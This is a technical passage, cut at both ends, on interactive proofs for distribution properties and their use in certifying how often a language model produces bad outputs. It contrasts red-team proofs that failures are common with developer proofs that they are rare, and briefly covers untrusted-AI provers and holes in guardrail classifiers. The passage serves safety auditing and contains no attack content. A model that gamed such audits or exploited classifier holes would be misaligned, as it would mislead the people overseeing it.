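where the sum runs over all consecutive pairs. Removing the less likely item from every pair that has two supported items would make D isolated, and the items removed have total probability at most this sum. So if D is ε-far from isolated, the sum is at least ε, and the prover errs on each sample with probability at least ε/2. For ε = 0.1, 270 samples leave a cheating prover less than a one in a million chance. With N = 2^100, the two messages together take about 7 kilobytes, whereas a verifier working alone would need roughly 2^50 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

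This applies the idea behind the graph-shuffling protocol to data. The verifier holds a secret random member of the set of possible originals, which has one member if the claim is true and often two if it is false.

### Why public coins help less

In a public-coin protocol, the prover does not see the samples and the verifier's messages cannot depend on them, so the verifier may as well draw them after the interaction ends.

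Chiesa and Gur use this to limit what any public-coin prover can do. Suppose a protocol exchanges c bits and uses s samples. A verifier without a prover can go through all 2^c possible conversations and check, with one set of samples, which of them would end in acceptance. It then works backwards through the conversations, averaging over its own coins and choosing the best reply for the prover at each step. This tells it how often the best prover would succeed. For the check to be right about all 2^c conversations at once, its error on each must be well below 2^−c, which takes a number of repetitions proportional to c. A tester can therefore manage with about c · s samples and no prover, which means that

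c · s ≥ constant · (samples needed without a prover),

however many rounds the protocol has. For the isolated property with N = 2^100, either the bits or the samples must number at least around 2^25, or 34 million, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

A public-coin protocol for support size comes close to this limit. Suppose N = 10^12 and every item in the support has probability at least 1/N. The prover claims that the support has at most N/4 items, and the verifier must reject if the support has at least N/2.

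1. The parties divide the items into a million blocks of a million each, and the prover states how many items in each block belong to the support. The total must be at most N/4.
2. The verifier picks 30 blocks at random, and the prover lists the support items in them. The lists must match the stated numbers.
3. The verifier draws 40 million samples and rejects if any of them lies in one of the 30 blocks but is not on its list.

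If the support has N/2 items, the prover's numbers leave out at least a quarter of all items, so at least one block in seven is missing an eighth or more of its items. The 30 blocks include such a block with probability 0.99. That block's missing items have total probability at least 1.25 × 10^−7, so 40 million samples hit one of them with probability above 0.99. The lists take about 20 megabytes. The verifier needs far fewer than tens of billions of samples, but Fortnow's protocol needs only a constant number because its verifier can send the prover a hint about a sample.

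Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion of private coins into public ones does not remove this difference. In that conversion, the prover supplies the verifier's coins, but in the shifting protocol the question also depends on a sample. If the prover supplied the sample too, the verifier could not check that D ever produces it. The verifier also does not know how likely each sample is, so it cannot turn the original proof into a claim about the size of a known set of possibilities. Chiesa and Gur note that the conversion does work for verifiers who look up chosen positions in a long input, since they can look up whatever the prover refers to.

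### Properties that ignore the items' names

Renaming the items does not change D's support size, entropy, or distance from uniform. Researchers call such properties label-invariant. They depend only on how many items have each probability, so a verifier can check any of them once it has a reliable histogram of the probabilities.

Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum showed in 2022 that a prover can help verify every label-invariant property. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) describes their result as a two-message private-coin protocol in which the verifier needs about √N samples, up to logarithmic factors. For N = 10^12, the verifier can check a claimed support size or entropy with roughly a million samples, while testing without a prover would take tens of billions. No protocol that covers every label-invariant property can use many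 fewer samples, because uniformity is one of these properties and verifying it already takes about √N.

Herman gave a public-coin version in 2024 that uses about N^(2/3) samples, or a hundred million in this example. Its verifier obtains a list of samples, each labelled with an estimate of its probability that is accurate on average. One of the checks counts items that appear three times, and such triples start to appear in samples from a uniform distribution at around N^(2/3) draws. Chiesa and Gur's theorem only implies that the number of bits exchanged times the number of samples must be at least on the order of N/log N, which would allow a protocol with about 200,000 of each. Du and colleagues say this gap is unresolved.

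Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs for Distribution Testing with Conditional Oracles*, credit Herman and Rothblum with a 2023 protocol whose honest prover runs in polynomial time, and a 2024 extension to properties that circuits of polynomial size and limited depth can decide. In 2025 Herman and Rothblum gave arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power, for any property that a polynomial-time algorithm could decide from a full list of the probabilities. The verifier in all these protocols still needs on the order of √N samples.

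#### Provers who have not learned everything

An honest prover usually has to know all of D, and learning D can take on the order of N samples. In *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions*, Goldreich and Rothblum (2025) ask whether the prover can use fewer samples than learning requires while the verifier uses fewer than testing requires.

Their example uses a polynomial p of degree d over a finite field with n elements. The items are all n² pairs of field elements, and the prover claims that the support of D lies on the curve of points (e, p(e)) for some such p. Any d values of a random polynomial of degree d look like independent random values, so a tester needs more than d samples. The honest prover reconstructs a suitable p from a number of samples proportional to d and sends it. The verifier then checks that its own samples lie on the curve, and the number it needs depends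 only on ε.

Goldreich and Rothblum also consider the stronger claim that D is uniform over the whole curve. The weaker claim limits the support to n of the n² pairs, so it is a claim of smallness. The stronger claim adds that all n points occur equally often, which raises the number of samples the verifier needs from a constant to the order of √n.

In this first example, learning D takes no more samples than testing the property, so the prover saves nothing. Goldreich and Rothblum add a random bit to each point, which makes learning much harder without affecting the test. They admit that the resulting properties are artificial. Herman and Rothblum proved in 2025 that many natural properties for which a prover helps the verifier have no proofs that save samples for both parties.

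### Hiding the samples from the prover

The verifier's samples may be sensitive, such as patients' records. The prover in the shifting protocol recovers every sample exactly, and so does the prover in Fortnow's protocol when the claim is true. Du and colleagues ask what is still possible if the verifier must protect its samples from the prover.

They use differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect what others see. A protocol has privacy parameters ε and δ if adding or removing one sample makes the probability of any set of transcripts at most e^ε times what it was, plus δ. (This ε is separate from the distance used above.) A smaller ε means more privacy.

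Du and colleagues prove that private coins give essentially no advantage in two-message protocols with strong privacy. If such a protocol uses s samples, with ε at most on the order of 1/√s and δ at most on the order of 1/s^2.5, a public-coin protocol can do the same job with essentially the same sample count, bit count and level of privacy. For 10,000 samples, the limit on ε is around 0.01.

With so much privacy, the verifier's message hardly depends on the particular samples. Du and colleagues first make the message replicable, meaning that a fresh set of samples would probably produce the same message if the random bits were the same. The verifier can then send only random bits. The prover knows D, so it can work out a message that the verifier might well have sent and return that message with its answer. The verifier accepts with a probability that depends on how likely its own samples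 were to produce that message. The original message told the prover almost nothing about the samples, so the verifier loses nothing by leaving it out.

Private coins reduce the number of samples and bits if ε is allowed to grow to around log s. The samples are easier to keep private in public-coin protocols, where only the final decision can reveal anything about them. Any public-coin protocol can be made private by using about 6/ε times as many samples. For Herman's protocol, Du and colleagues reduce this factor to about ε^(−2/3), or 4.6 instead of 60 when ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They have withdrawn an earlier version's claims about private arguments because of an error.

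### Comparing two items

Biswas and colleagues also let the verifier name two items and receive one of them, chosen in proportion to their probabilities under D. If D is uniform on its support, the verifier can test whether a string c from the prover belongs to the support by comparing it with one of its own samples. The comparison returns c half the time if c is in the support and never otherwise. Twenty comparisons are enough to detect a false member with an error below one in a million.

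The verifier now has both a membership test and secret random members, so the prover can show that the support is large or that it is small. Suppose there are N = 2^40 items and the distribution D is uniform on either 2^20 or 2^30 of them.

- To show that the support is large, the verifier sends 5,000 random items and the prover has to return one that belongs to the support. The larger support contains about five of them on average, and the smaller one contains any with probability below 0.5 percent.
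- To show that the support is small, the verifier hides one of its samples among 5,000 random items, and the prover has to pick it out. With the smaller support, it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. With the larger one, about five other items look just as plausible, and it succeeds about one time in five.

These are the set lower-bound and upper-bound protocols with the cell written out as a list. A hash function could describe a cell in about a hundred bits, at least when D is exactly uniform on its support. The protocol of Biswas and colleagues instead sends the items themselves, and when the support has fewer than about √N items, the prover lists the whole support. The messages therefore contain at most around √N items.

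#### The prover who shifts every answer

For an uneven distribution, the verifier needs the histogram of probabilities. It might send some samples to the prover, ask for the probability of each, and compare pairs of samples to check that the ratios are right. Biswas and colleagues show how a prover can defeat this method by multiplying every answer by the same factor.

Suppose N = 2^80 and D is uniform over 2^20 items. The prover claims that every sample has probability 2^−40, as if the support had 2^40 items. The verifier can't detect this false claim by comparing pairs of samples, because a comparison tests only the ratio of two probabilities, and that ratio is 1 for both the true and the claimed values.

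The verifier can stop this if it knows the probability of one item y, because it can then find the probabilities of the others by comparing them with y. It asks the prover for the probability of y, then uses samples and comparisons to estimate the total probability of all the items about as likely as y. Dividing this total by the claimed probability of y gives the number of such items that the claim implies. A prover that understates the probability of y by a factor of a million therefore overstates the number of items by the same factor. D is nearly uniform over these items, so the verifier can check their number with the two support-size protocols. Items with very different probabilities take a great many comparisons, so the verifier repeats the whole procedure for one item at each level of probability that matters.

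With this method, Biswas and colleagues can verify any label-invariant property with a number of samples and comparisons that is polynomial in log N, for a fixed distance. Without a prover, testing some of these properties takes on the order of N^(1/3) comparisons. The method requires truthful answers to the comparisons. If the prover supplied them, it could make any string look like a member of the support, and the verifier would again have only its samples.

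## Proving that a model's bad outputs are numerous

Someone who can run an AI model can test membership in the set of its failures. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random with probabilities it computes from the text so far. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a short string of bits, the seed. Anyone who runs the model from the same seed should get the same reply and can check whether it is bad.

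### The bad-output set

Suppose a 256-bit seed determines all the randomness in one run, both the choice of prompt from an agreed distribution, such as questions built from templates, and the sampling of the reply. A reply passes if it satisfies an agreed rule, such as "the reply contains none of the strings on this list". The bad-output set S contains every seed whose reply fails. The verifier can test whether a seed is in S by running the model once and applying the rule.

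Counting seeds measures the probability of a bad output, not the number of different bad outputs. Suppose model A has only one bad output, a forbidden sentence it produces in one run out of a thousand, while model B can produce a million forbidden texts, each with probability 10^−15. Model B has a million times as many bad outputs, but only about 2^226 bad seeds, compared with about 2^246 for model A.

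A long reply uses far more than 256 random bits, so a pseudorandom generator has to stretch the seed. If the model and the rule behave the same way on the generator's numbers as on truly random ones, the density of S matches the probability of a bad output under true randomness.

### A red team's claim

Suppose a red team, a group that looks for a model's failures, claims that the model's bad outputs have density 2^−30, or about one run in a billion, so |S| = 2^226. Nobody appears to have published a proof of such a claim using the set lower-bound protocol. The construction here applies the 1986 lemma directly, with the bounds that Aiello and Hastad give.

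1. The verifier draws a random matrix H with 256 rows and 221 columns and a random 221-bit target z, and sends both to the red team. They take about 7 kilobytes.
2. The red team replies with a seed s.
3. The verifier accepts if sH = z and the model's output on s fails the rule.

The target's cell contains about 2^35 seeds. If the claim is true, about 32 of them are bad, and the red team can expect to find one after roughly 2^30 runs. The verifier then accepts with probability at least 31/32. If the density is 2^−40 or less, the cell contains at most 1/32 of a bad seed on average, so the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/32. The verifier runs the model once in either case. As before, eleven repetitions reduce the chance of error to below one in two million.

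The honest prover's search for graph non-isomorphism was far too long to carry out, but the red team's search is feasible because its length depends on the density of S, not on the number of seeds. The condition sH = z gives 221 linear equations in 256 unknown bits, which usually leaves 35 bits free. The red team solves the equations once and then tries the solutions in turn, so every seed it tries is already in the cell. A thousand machines, each completing ten runs per second, would need about 30 hours for one cell and two weeks for eleven.

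The red team may also be able to skip most of the runs. It can generate the prompt for each seed without running the model, so if one in a thousand prompts produces nearly all the bad outputs, it needs only about a million runs per cell. Steering the model towards bad text is not enough, because the red team would still have to find a seed in the cell that makes the original model produce that text.

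#### What the verifier saves

Without a prover, a verifier would need about 2^30 runs on average to see its first bad output, because an event of probability μ comes up about once in 1/μ ordinary runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). To reduce its chance of seeing no bad output to 1/32, it would need about 3.7 billion runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, and the probability here, 2^−30, is just below that range.

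Other methods need fewer runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which samples from a model altered to misbehave more often and then corrects for the alteration. The paper reports that this takes 5 percent as many samples as plain sampling. With the same saving, the verifier here would still need almost 200 million runs.

#### A narrower gap

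The gap between densities of 2^−30 and 2^−40 is wide. The usual way to handle a narrower gap is to use tuples, but this does not work for a real red team. To separate densities of 2^−30 and 2^−31 with ten-tuples, the verifier would use 2255-bit hashes. At the higher density, about 32 of the 2^2260 ten-tuples of bad seeds would land in the target's cell, but no red team could find one.

With 227-bit hashes, the 1,769 repetitions calculated earlier for a gap of 2 are enough to tell these densities apart. Each cell contains about 2^29 seeds, so the red team makes up to 950 billion runs in total, while the verifier makes at most 1,769.

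### Related proofs about AI models

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, use almost the same set-up. A random string determines a prompt, the model answers it, and a yes-or-no rule scores the answer. The model's owner claims a rate, such as the share of harmful answers, and an auditor checks whether the true rate is within a margin g of the claim.

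In the simplest version, the auditor sends a short description of about 1/g² random strings, and the owner reports the score for each. The auditor checks that the average fits the claim, then recomputes about 1/g randomly chosen scores. To shift the average by g, the owner has to lie about at least a fraction g of the scores, so the auditor will probably catch a lie. Ignoring constants, a margin g of one percentage point requires 10,000 runs by the owner and 100 by the auditor.

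For a margin of 2^−30, Couteau and colleagues' auditor would need about a billion runs, as many as it takes to find a bad output unaided. The set lower-bound protocol needs only one run because it doesn't check, as their auditor does, that bad outputs are no more common than the owner claims. At such low rates, that check is the part that needs so many runs.

Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol appears in *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, an untrusted AI builds a copy f of a trusted function g, such as a person's judgement, and a human has to flag the inputs on which the copy may be wrong. The human tests g on many random inputs and considers the set B of all functions from a known family that agree with g on all of those inputs. For a new input x, the AI has to prove that more than 99 percent of the functions in B give the same answer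 as f, and the human flags x if the AI fails.

The AI could make this easier by understating the size of B, so the human first has it prove the exact size using a longer interactive proof. The post is purely theoretical because the AI needs unlimited computing power. The set measured in the post contains candidate functions, not bad outputs.

Other work on AI models addresses parts of this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives interactive proofs with a single untrusted AI as the prover, but they verify computations that consult a source such as human judgement, not the sizes of sets. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses hashing to count the inputs on which a network has a given property, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts a network's unsafe inputs with verification tools. Neither of these two papers involves an untrusted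 prover.

### What one bad output proves

Red teams often publish examples of bad outputs instead of a proof that such outputs are numerous. A single bad seed proves only that S is not empty, and so that its density is at least 2^−256. Even a billion bad seeds would prove only that the density is at least about 2^−226.

To judge from one example how common bad outputs are, a reader would need to know how many runs it took to find it. One bad output in a thousand random runs suggests a density near one in a thousand, but the reader can't check that the red team made only a thousand runs. With the protocol, the reader doesn't need this number, because the verifier chose the cell and only the 2^35 seeds in it can help the red team, however many runs it makes.

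The existence of a bad output is also unsurprising. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that some prompts produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples, and that many prompts that had looked safe produced harmful replies when sampled repeatedly.

A published output can prove more if the verifier can see the probability the model gives to each token. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a whole reply. Adding up the probabilities of different harmful replies gives a lower bound on the chance of harm for a fixed prompt. The bound holds with certainty, however the researchers found the replies. Plain sampling often finds no harmful reply and so gives a lower bound of zero.

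The method works best when a few replies account for much of the probability. A 500-token reply in which every token had probability 0.9 has probability about 2^−76, so it would take about 2^46 such replies to reach a total of 2^−30. But Nazeri and colleagues assume that a reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so if the first 100 tokens already break the rule, that opening counts on its own, with probability about 2^−15. To bound the density of S, the verifier must also multiply by the probability of drawing the prompt.

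The set lower-bound protocol does not need token probabilities, and it works even if the bad outputs are all different and individually very unlikely.

### What the parties must settle first

The parties must fix the model, the prompt distribution and the rule before the verifier draws H and z. Otherwise the red team could choose a prompt generator after seeing the hash. If it had a hundred to choose from, each with density 2^−40, it would have about a 95 percent chance of finding one that lets it pass a single run. The verifier also needs its own copy of the model or a server it trusts, because a developer who runs the model for the verifier could substitute a harmless reply.

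As before, the hash can come from public randomness that the red team does not control. Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery draw, reasoning that anyone able to rig one would have more profitable uses for that ability. The red team could then publish eleven seeds, 352 bytes in all, and anyone could check them with eleven runs of the model.

The proof applies only to that model, rule and prompt distribution, and Couteau and colleagues note that changing any of them requires a new certificate. They also show that if generated prompts and real ones differ by a total variation distance of τ, the rates of bad outputs can differ by up to τ. A density of 2^−30 on generated prompts therefore guarantees nothing about real users unless τ is below about one in a billion.

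#### Getting the same output twice

The verifier must also be able to reproduce the red team's run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the seed controls the random choice of tokens, but the same seed can still lead to different replies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and change which token is chosen.

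Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor gives identical results every time. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the lab's explanation for why replies still vary is that a server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The lab rewrote the relevant routines to remove this effect. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but its throughput fell by about 61.5 percent.

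The red team and the verifier face a further obstacle if they use different types of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that makes the order of additions depend only on the size of the problem.

Imperfect reproduction hurts an honest red team more than it helps a dishonest one. If the verifier's machine reproduces a bad output only 90 percent of the time, the chance of accepting a true claim falls from 0.97 to 0.87. For a false claim, let w(s) be the probability that the verifier's run on seed s is bad. A cheating red team does best by sending the seed in the cell with the highest w(s), and this highest value is at most the sum of w(s) over the cell. On average over H and z, that sum is the total of w(s) over all seeds divided by 2^221. If a random run on the verifier's machine is bad with probability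 at most 2^−40, the red team passes with probability at most 1/32, as before. The red team must not be able to influence the verifier's machine.

### When the rule makes mistakes

A list of forbidden strings is an exact rule, but many kinds of harm are matters of judgement. Nazeri and colleagues allow the rule to be a trained classifier or a human moderator, and evaluators often use another language model as the judge. The protocol then measures the set of seeds whose outputs the judge flags, whether or not those outputs are really bad.

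False positives enlarge this set. Suppose a model never gives a bad output, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. The cell contains about 34 million flagged seeds, and the red team can easily find one. This proves that the judge flags more than 2^−40 of the model's outputs, but not that the model gives any bad outputs. For the proof to support the original claim, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be far below one in a billion, and nobody could measure so low a rate by checking examples by hand.

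False negatives only make the red team's task harder. If the judge misses half the bad outputs, the cell contains about 16 flagged seeds instead of 32, and the verifier still accepts a true claim with probability at least 15/16.

The verifier can itself judge the output to reduce the damage from false positives. It sees only one output per run of the protocol, so it can use a panel of experts. Suppose the panel's mistakes are random, and it misjudges any harmless output with a probability of at most 1 percent each time. The red team submits only one output, so these mistakes raise its chance of convincing the verifier by at most one percentage point. But if the panel always misjudges certain kinds of output, the red team can search the cell for one of them, so all such outputs count towards the size of the set.

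A strict rule is therefore safer than a lenient one. If the panel accepts only clear-cut cases, a red team has far fewer borderline outputs to exploit, and a true claim still passes with probability at least 7/8 if the clear-cut cases make up a quarter of the bad outputs.

Couteau and colleagues study a related problem, in which the owner and the auditor judge some outputs differently. For a yes-or-no rule, their protocol works if the margin g is more than twice the share of outputs on which the two may disagree, and they prove that no protocol can work below that threshold. With a margin of four percentage points, the owner and auditor can disagree on almost 2 percent of outputs. With a margin of 2^−30, the two would have to agree on all but about one output in two billion.

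## Proving that a model's bad outputs are few

A developer who wants to certify a model has to prove that the bad-output set S is small, whereas the red team had to prove that it was large. Suppose the developer claims that S has density 2^−40, about one run in a trillion, so |S| = 2^216. The verifier wants to reject the claim if the density is really 2^−30, which makes |S| = 2^226. These are the same two sizes as in the previous section.

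Fortnow's set upper-bound protocol applies to this claim if the verifier holds a secret random member of S, here a bad seed that the developer has not seen. Nobody seems to have tried this on an AI model, so the figures below are deduced from the lemmas of Fortnow and of Aiello and Hastad.

### The developer's search

The verifier hashes its secret bad seed s with a random matrix of 256 rows and 221 columns, sends the developer the matrix and the hash, and accepts if the developer names s. The verifier does not run the model. About 34 billion seeds (2^35) have that hash, and the developer runs the model on them until one produces a bad output. If the claim is true, the expected number of bad seeds among them other than s is 1/32, so the first bad seed the developer finds is s with probability at least 31/32.

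If the density is 2^−30, about 32 other bad seeds share the cell with s, and the developer has to guess s. Aiello and Hastad's formula limits the developer's chance of success to about 0.16, and the counting argument in the 1987 section lowers the limit to 1/32.

An honest developer needs 2^34 runs on average to find s, about halfway through the cell. The thousand machines of the previous section would need 20 days for this and about seven months for eleven repetitions. A red team can limit its search to prompts it thinks are promising, because any bad seed in the cell is enough. The developer may not be able to take this shortcut, because it has to find one particular failure, which may lie among prompts it considers harmless.

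### Where the secret seed comes from

The verifier can get a uniformly random bad seed by running the model on random seeds until one fails. If the developer's claim is true, this takes 2^40 runs on average, or about three and a half years on a thousand machines.

The verifier would see a failure within 3.7 billion runs with probability 31/32 if the density were 2^−30, but with probability only 0.3 percent if it were 2^−40. It can therefore accept the claim if it sees no failure in that many runs, about one three-hundredth of the number it would need to find its first secret seed. To bring both kinds of error below one in two million, it can make 25 billion runs and accept if at most three fail. Finding the eleven secret seeds needed for the same reliability would take about 12 trillion runs.

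Sampling has to rule out only the larger density, while finding a secret seed requires waiting for an event that occurs at the smaller density. The wider the gap between the two densities, the worse the protocol compares with sampling.

Importance sampling finds failures faster by running an altered model that fails more often, but the seeds it finds are not uniformly random among the bad seeds. To correct for this, the verifier needs to know how much more often the altered model produces each failure, and the same correction gives an estimate of the density of bad seeds. If the verifier trusts a red team to find a uniformly random bad seed and keep it secret, it can instead ask how many runs the search took and estimate the density from that.

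#### Seeds from incidents and red teams

We may already have a bad seed because something went wrong in use or a red team found one. Getting it takes no extra work, but it isn't drawn uniformly from the bad seeds.

Suppose S has 2^226 members, of which 2^216 come from prompts in Welsh, and the red team tests only Welsh prompts. A developer who knows this can run the model on only the Welsh seeds in the cell. With probability at least 31/32, s is the only member of S among them, so the developer passes even though S is about a thousand times larger than claimed. The protocol therefore shows only that failures on Welsh prompts are few.

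A real incident may also correspond to no seed. S contains seeds of the agreed prompt generator, which may be unable to produce what the user typed. In that case, the verifier has nothing to hash.

The protocol can't start if nobody has found a bad output, which is the situation a careful developer hopes for. It therefore could not certify a model that never fails. The verifier can't solve this by declaring some harmless seeds bad and hiding one of them. An honest developer would need to know which seeds were declared bad to find the hidden one, and a developer who knows them passes no matter how many real failures the model has.

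Protocols for unknown distributions, such as the one in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024), do not solve this problem either, because the √N samples they need would be about 2^128 for 256-bit strings.

#### What the developer must not learn

The secret s can leak if the verifier searches for bad seeds on the developer's servers, because the developer sees every seed and reply and can apply the rule itself. The verifier therefore needs its own copy of the model. It must also choose its seeds with private randomness, because a developer could find s by repeating a search that tried seeds in a predictable order.

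Partial leaks matter too. In the running example, five bits of information about s are enough to make the protocol worthless, and an incident report can easily reveal that much. At density 2^−30, the cell contains about 33 bad seeds. If one bad reply in 33 is in French, and the developer learns that the bad reply was in French, it can often pick out s.

Finally, the proof convinces only the verifier who held the secret, because an outsider who reads the messages later can't tell whether the verifier passed s to the developer beforehand. The red team's proof depends only on public random bits, so anyone with the model can check it.

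### Accusers and developers

The two proofs put very different burdens on the parties. The table gives the costs of one run of each protocol.

| | Red team proves density 2^−30 | Developer proves density 2^−40 |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs | A copy of the model | A uniform bad seed unknown to the developer |
| Model runs by the verifier | 1 | None in the protocol, about 2^40 to find the seed |
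| Model runs by the prover | About 2^30 | About 2^34 |
| Can outsiders check it later? | Yes | No |

An accuser can therefore prove efficiently to anyone that a model's bad outputs are many, but a developer has no equally efficient way to convince everyone that they are few. The developer could try to use this by inviting accusers to prove their case. The verifier would publish a random target, and the developer would offer a reward for any bad seed in the target's cell. If nobody claimed the reward, that would be some evidence that the cell was empty.

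But an unclaimed reward would be weak evidence that the cell is empty if accusers had not searched it thoroughly. At density 2^−30 an accuser needs about a billion runs to find a bad seed in the cell, so a small reward might go unclaimed because nobody looked, and the verifier cannot tell this from an empty cell.

### When sampling is enough

For moderate failure rates, the developer doesn't need an interactive proof, because the verifier can sample. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for bounding an unknown probability from repeated trials. If n independent runs produce no failure, the upper end of the interval is

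1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the chance that the interval misses the true rate. For α = 0.01 this is about 5.3/n. The next table shows how many failure-free runs the verifier needs for different ceilings, and how long a thousand machines would take at ten runs per second each.

| Ceiling on the failure rate | Runs without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 5,296 | Half a second |
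| One in a million | 5.3 million | 9 minutes |
| 2^−30, about one in a billion | 5.7 billion | A week |
| 2^−40, about one in a trillion | 5.8 trillion | 18 years |

Sampling can easily establish a ceiling of one in a million on a model's failure rate, and a large developer or a well-funded regulator could use it to establish one in a billion. For many purposes, this makes the protocols unnecessary. Sampling is not enough when a model runs so often that a failure rate of one in a billion is still too high. At ten billion runs a day, that rate would mean about ten failures every day.

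The verifier has to do most of this work itself, because recomputing a small sample of the developer's runs would rarely expose a lie. Suppose the developer makes the 3.7 billion runs on public random seeds and reports no failures, and the verifier recomputes a million of the runs. At density 2^−30, only three or four of the runs are likely to fail, so the developer has to lie about only those. The verifier would have about a one in a thousand chance of catching the developer.

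The verifier must draw the seeds after the developer has fixed the model, as with the red team's hash. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to behave well on those seeds.

For the red team's claim, the main danger was false positives from the judge, the rule that decides whether a reply is bad. For the developer's claim, the danger to the verifier is false negatives. If the judge misses 99 percent of bad outputs, the measured density is a hundred times too low, and more runs will not reveal the error. False positives hurt an honest developer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would flag 5.7 million replies in the sample for a 2^−30 ceiling, and someone would have to show that all of them were harmless.

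### What the 1987 evidence leaves open

The evidence against short proofs that a set is small applies to protocols that work for every set with a membership test, and it extends to protocols that work for every neural network because a network can encode a logical formula. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a network break a stated property. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, their construction matches each solution of the formula with exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs is #P-complete.

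Inputs that the network ignores can serve as padding, so a constant-message protocol for certifying that violations are few, if it worked for every network, would again collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

This argument limits the developer less than it seems to, because it does not rule out a useful saving in the verifier's work at a density of 2^−30. As with the padded sets, that density limits the formula to 30 variables, and the verifier could try all billion assignments. The argument concerns how the verifier's work grows as the claimed density falls. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no protocol for all networks can keep that work polynomial in the exponent, which would make certifying 2^−200 only somewhat more work than certifying 2^−20.

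It also doesn't rule out a proof for one particular network. For example, suppose the rule forbids ten specific tokens and the program that samples the reply never selects them. Then S is empty, and a verifier can check this by reading a few lines of code, whatever the network's weights are. This kind of proof works only for simple rules, though, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the restriction.

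For harder rules, the proof has to be based on the network itself. The algebraic protocol of the 1990s would require the prover to sum over all 2^256 seeds, so practical methods look for structure that lets them prove results about many inputs at once.

### Bounds for small networks

Verification tools for neural networks work mostly by bounding a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. Suppose a neuron with inputs x and y between 0 and 1 outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative, and an output above 1 is bad. If x is at most 1/2, the output can't exceed 1, so a single calculation shows that at most half of all inputs are bad. The true share is a quarter. Dividing the other half into smaller boxes and repeating the calculation on each brings the bound closer to a quarter.

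*The #DNN-Verification Problem* describes an exact counting method of this kind. For each box, a verification tool checks whether the box contains a violating input and whether it contains a non-violating one. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in two. On a tiny network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, the method finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs violate the property. The number of boxes grows too quickly for the method to handle even moderately large networks.

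*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds instead of an exact count. The algorithm adds up the probability of the boxes it has proved entirely good or entirely bad, and the undecided boxes account for the gap between the bounds. It can stop at any time, and the bounds are certain.

The algorithm was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that help crewless aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Running on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the algorithm bounded how often one network violated a safety property.

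- After ten seconds, the violation rate was between 0 and 3.31 percent.
- After a minute, it was between 0 and 1.55 percent.
- After an hour, it was between 0.08 and 0.29 percent.

An earlier tool took more than twelve hours to find the exact rate, 0.15 percent. For two other networks, the bounds were about 0.6 percentage points apart after an hour.

The number of inputs limits the method more than the number of neurons. Boetius and colleagues also verified networks that predict income from census data, to check whether they treated men and women alike. With a layer of ten neurons, the algorithm finished within half an hour for up to seven inputs but reached the one-hour time limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. With four inputs, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took little longer to verify than small ones, though the researchers caution that the larger networks may not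 have learned anything more complicated than the small ones did.

*BaB-prob* (2025) divides the problem by the values that enter a network's neurons instead of by the network's inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports that the computation needed for probabilistic branch and bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

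These bounds are still far from the developer's claim. The best gap after an hour, 0.21 percentage points, is more than two million times as large as a density of 2^−30. But if a tool can prove that no input in a region violates the property, the bound for that region is exactly zero. These tools offer certainty that sampling can't, but they aren't faster, since about 70,000 random inputs would typically measure a rate of 0.15 percent to within a tenth of its value.

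Certified counting with parity constraints is closer to the hashing protocols and needs no secret. But the developer's refutation for a random cell of 2^35 seeds would have to describe the whole model, and a modern language model is far larger than the binarized networks that Yang and colleagues handled. Running the model on every seed in the cell instead would take 34 billion runs, more than plain sampling needs.

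#### Filters for harmful text

Developers often add a guardrail classifier, a smaller model that blocks harmful text. A proof that the classifier misses little could support a claim that bad outputs are few. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies such classifiers on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It describes harmful content as regions in the model's internal representations rather than as a set of texts. It determines exactly whether the classifier flags everything inside regions made of boxes, and gives a probabilistic guarantee for regions described by a probability distribution.

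All the classifiers had holes, which are parts of a harmful region that the filter lets through. This result again supports the accuser, but a point in the representation space need not correspond to any text that someone could write. Even a classifier without holes would be safe only for the harmful content that the chosen regions represent.

### Bounds for language models

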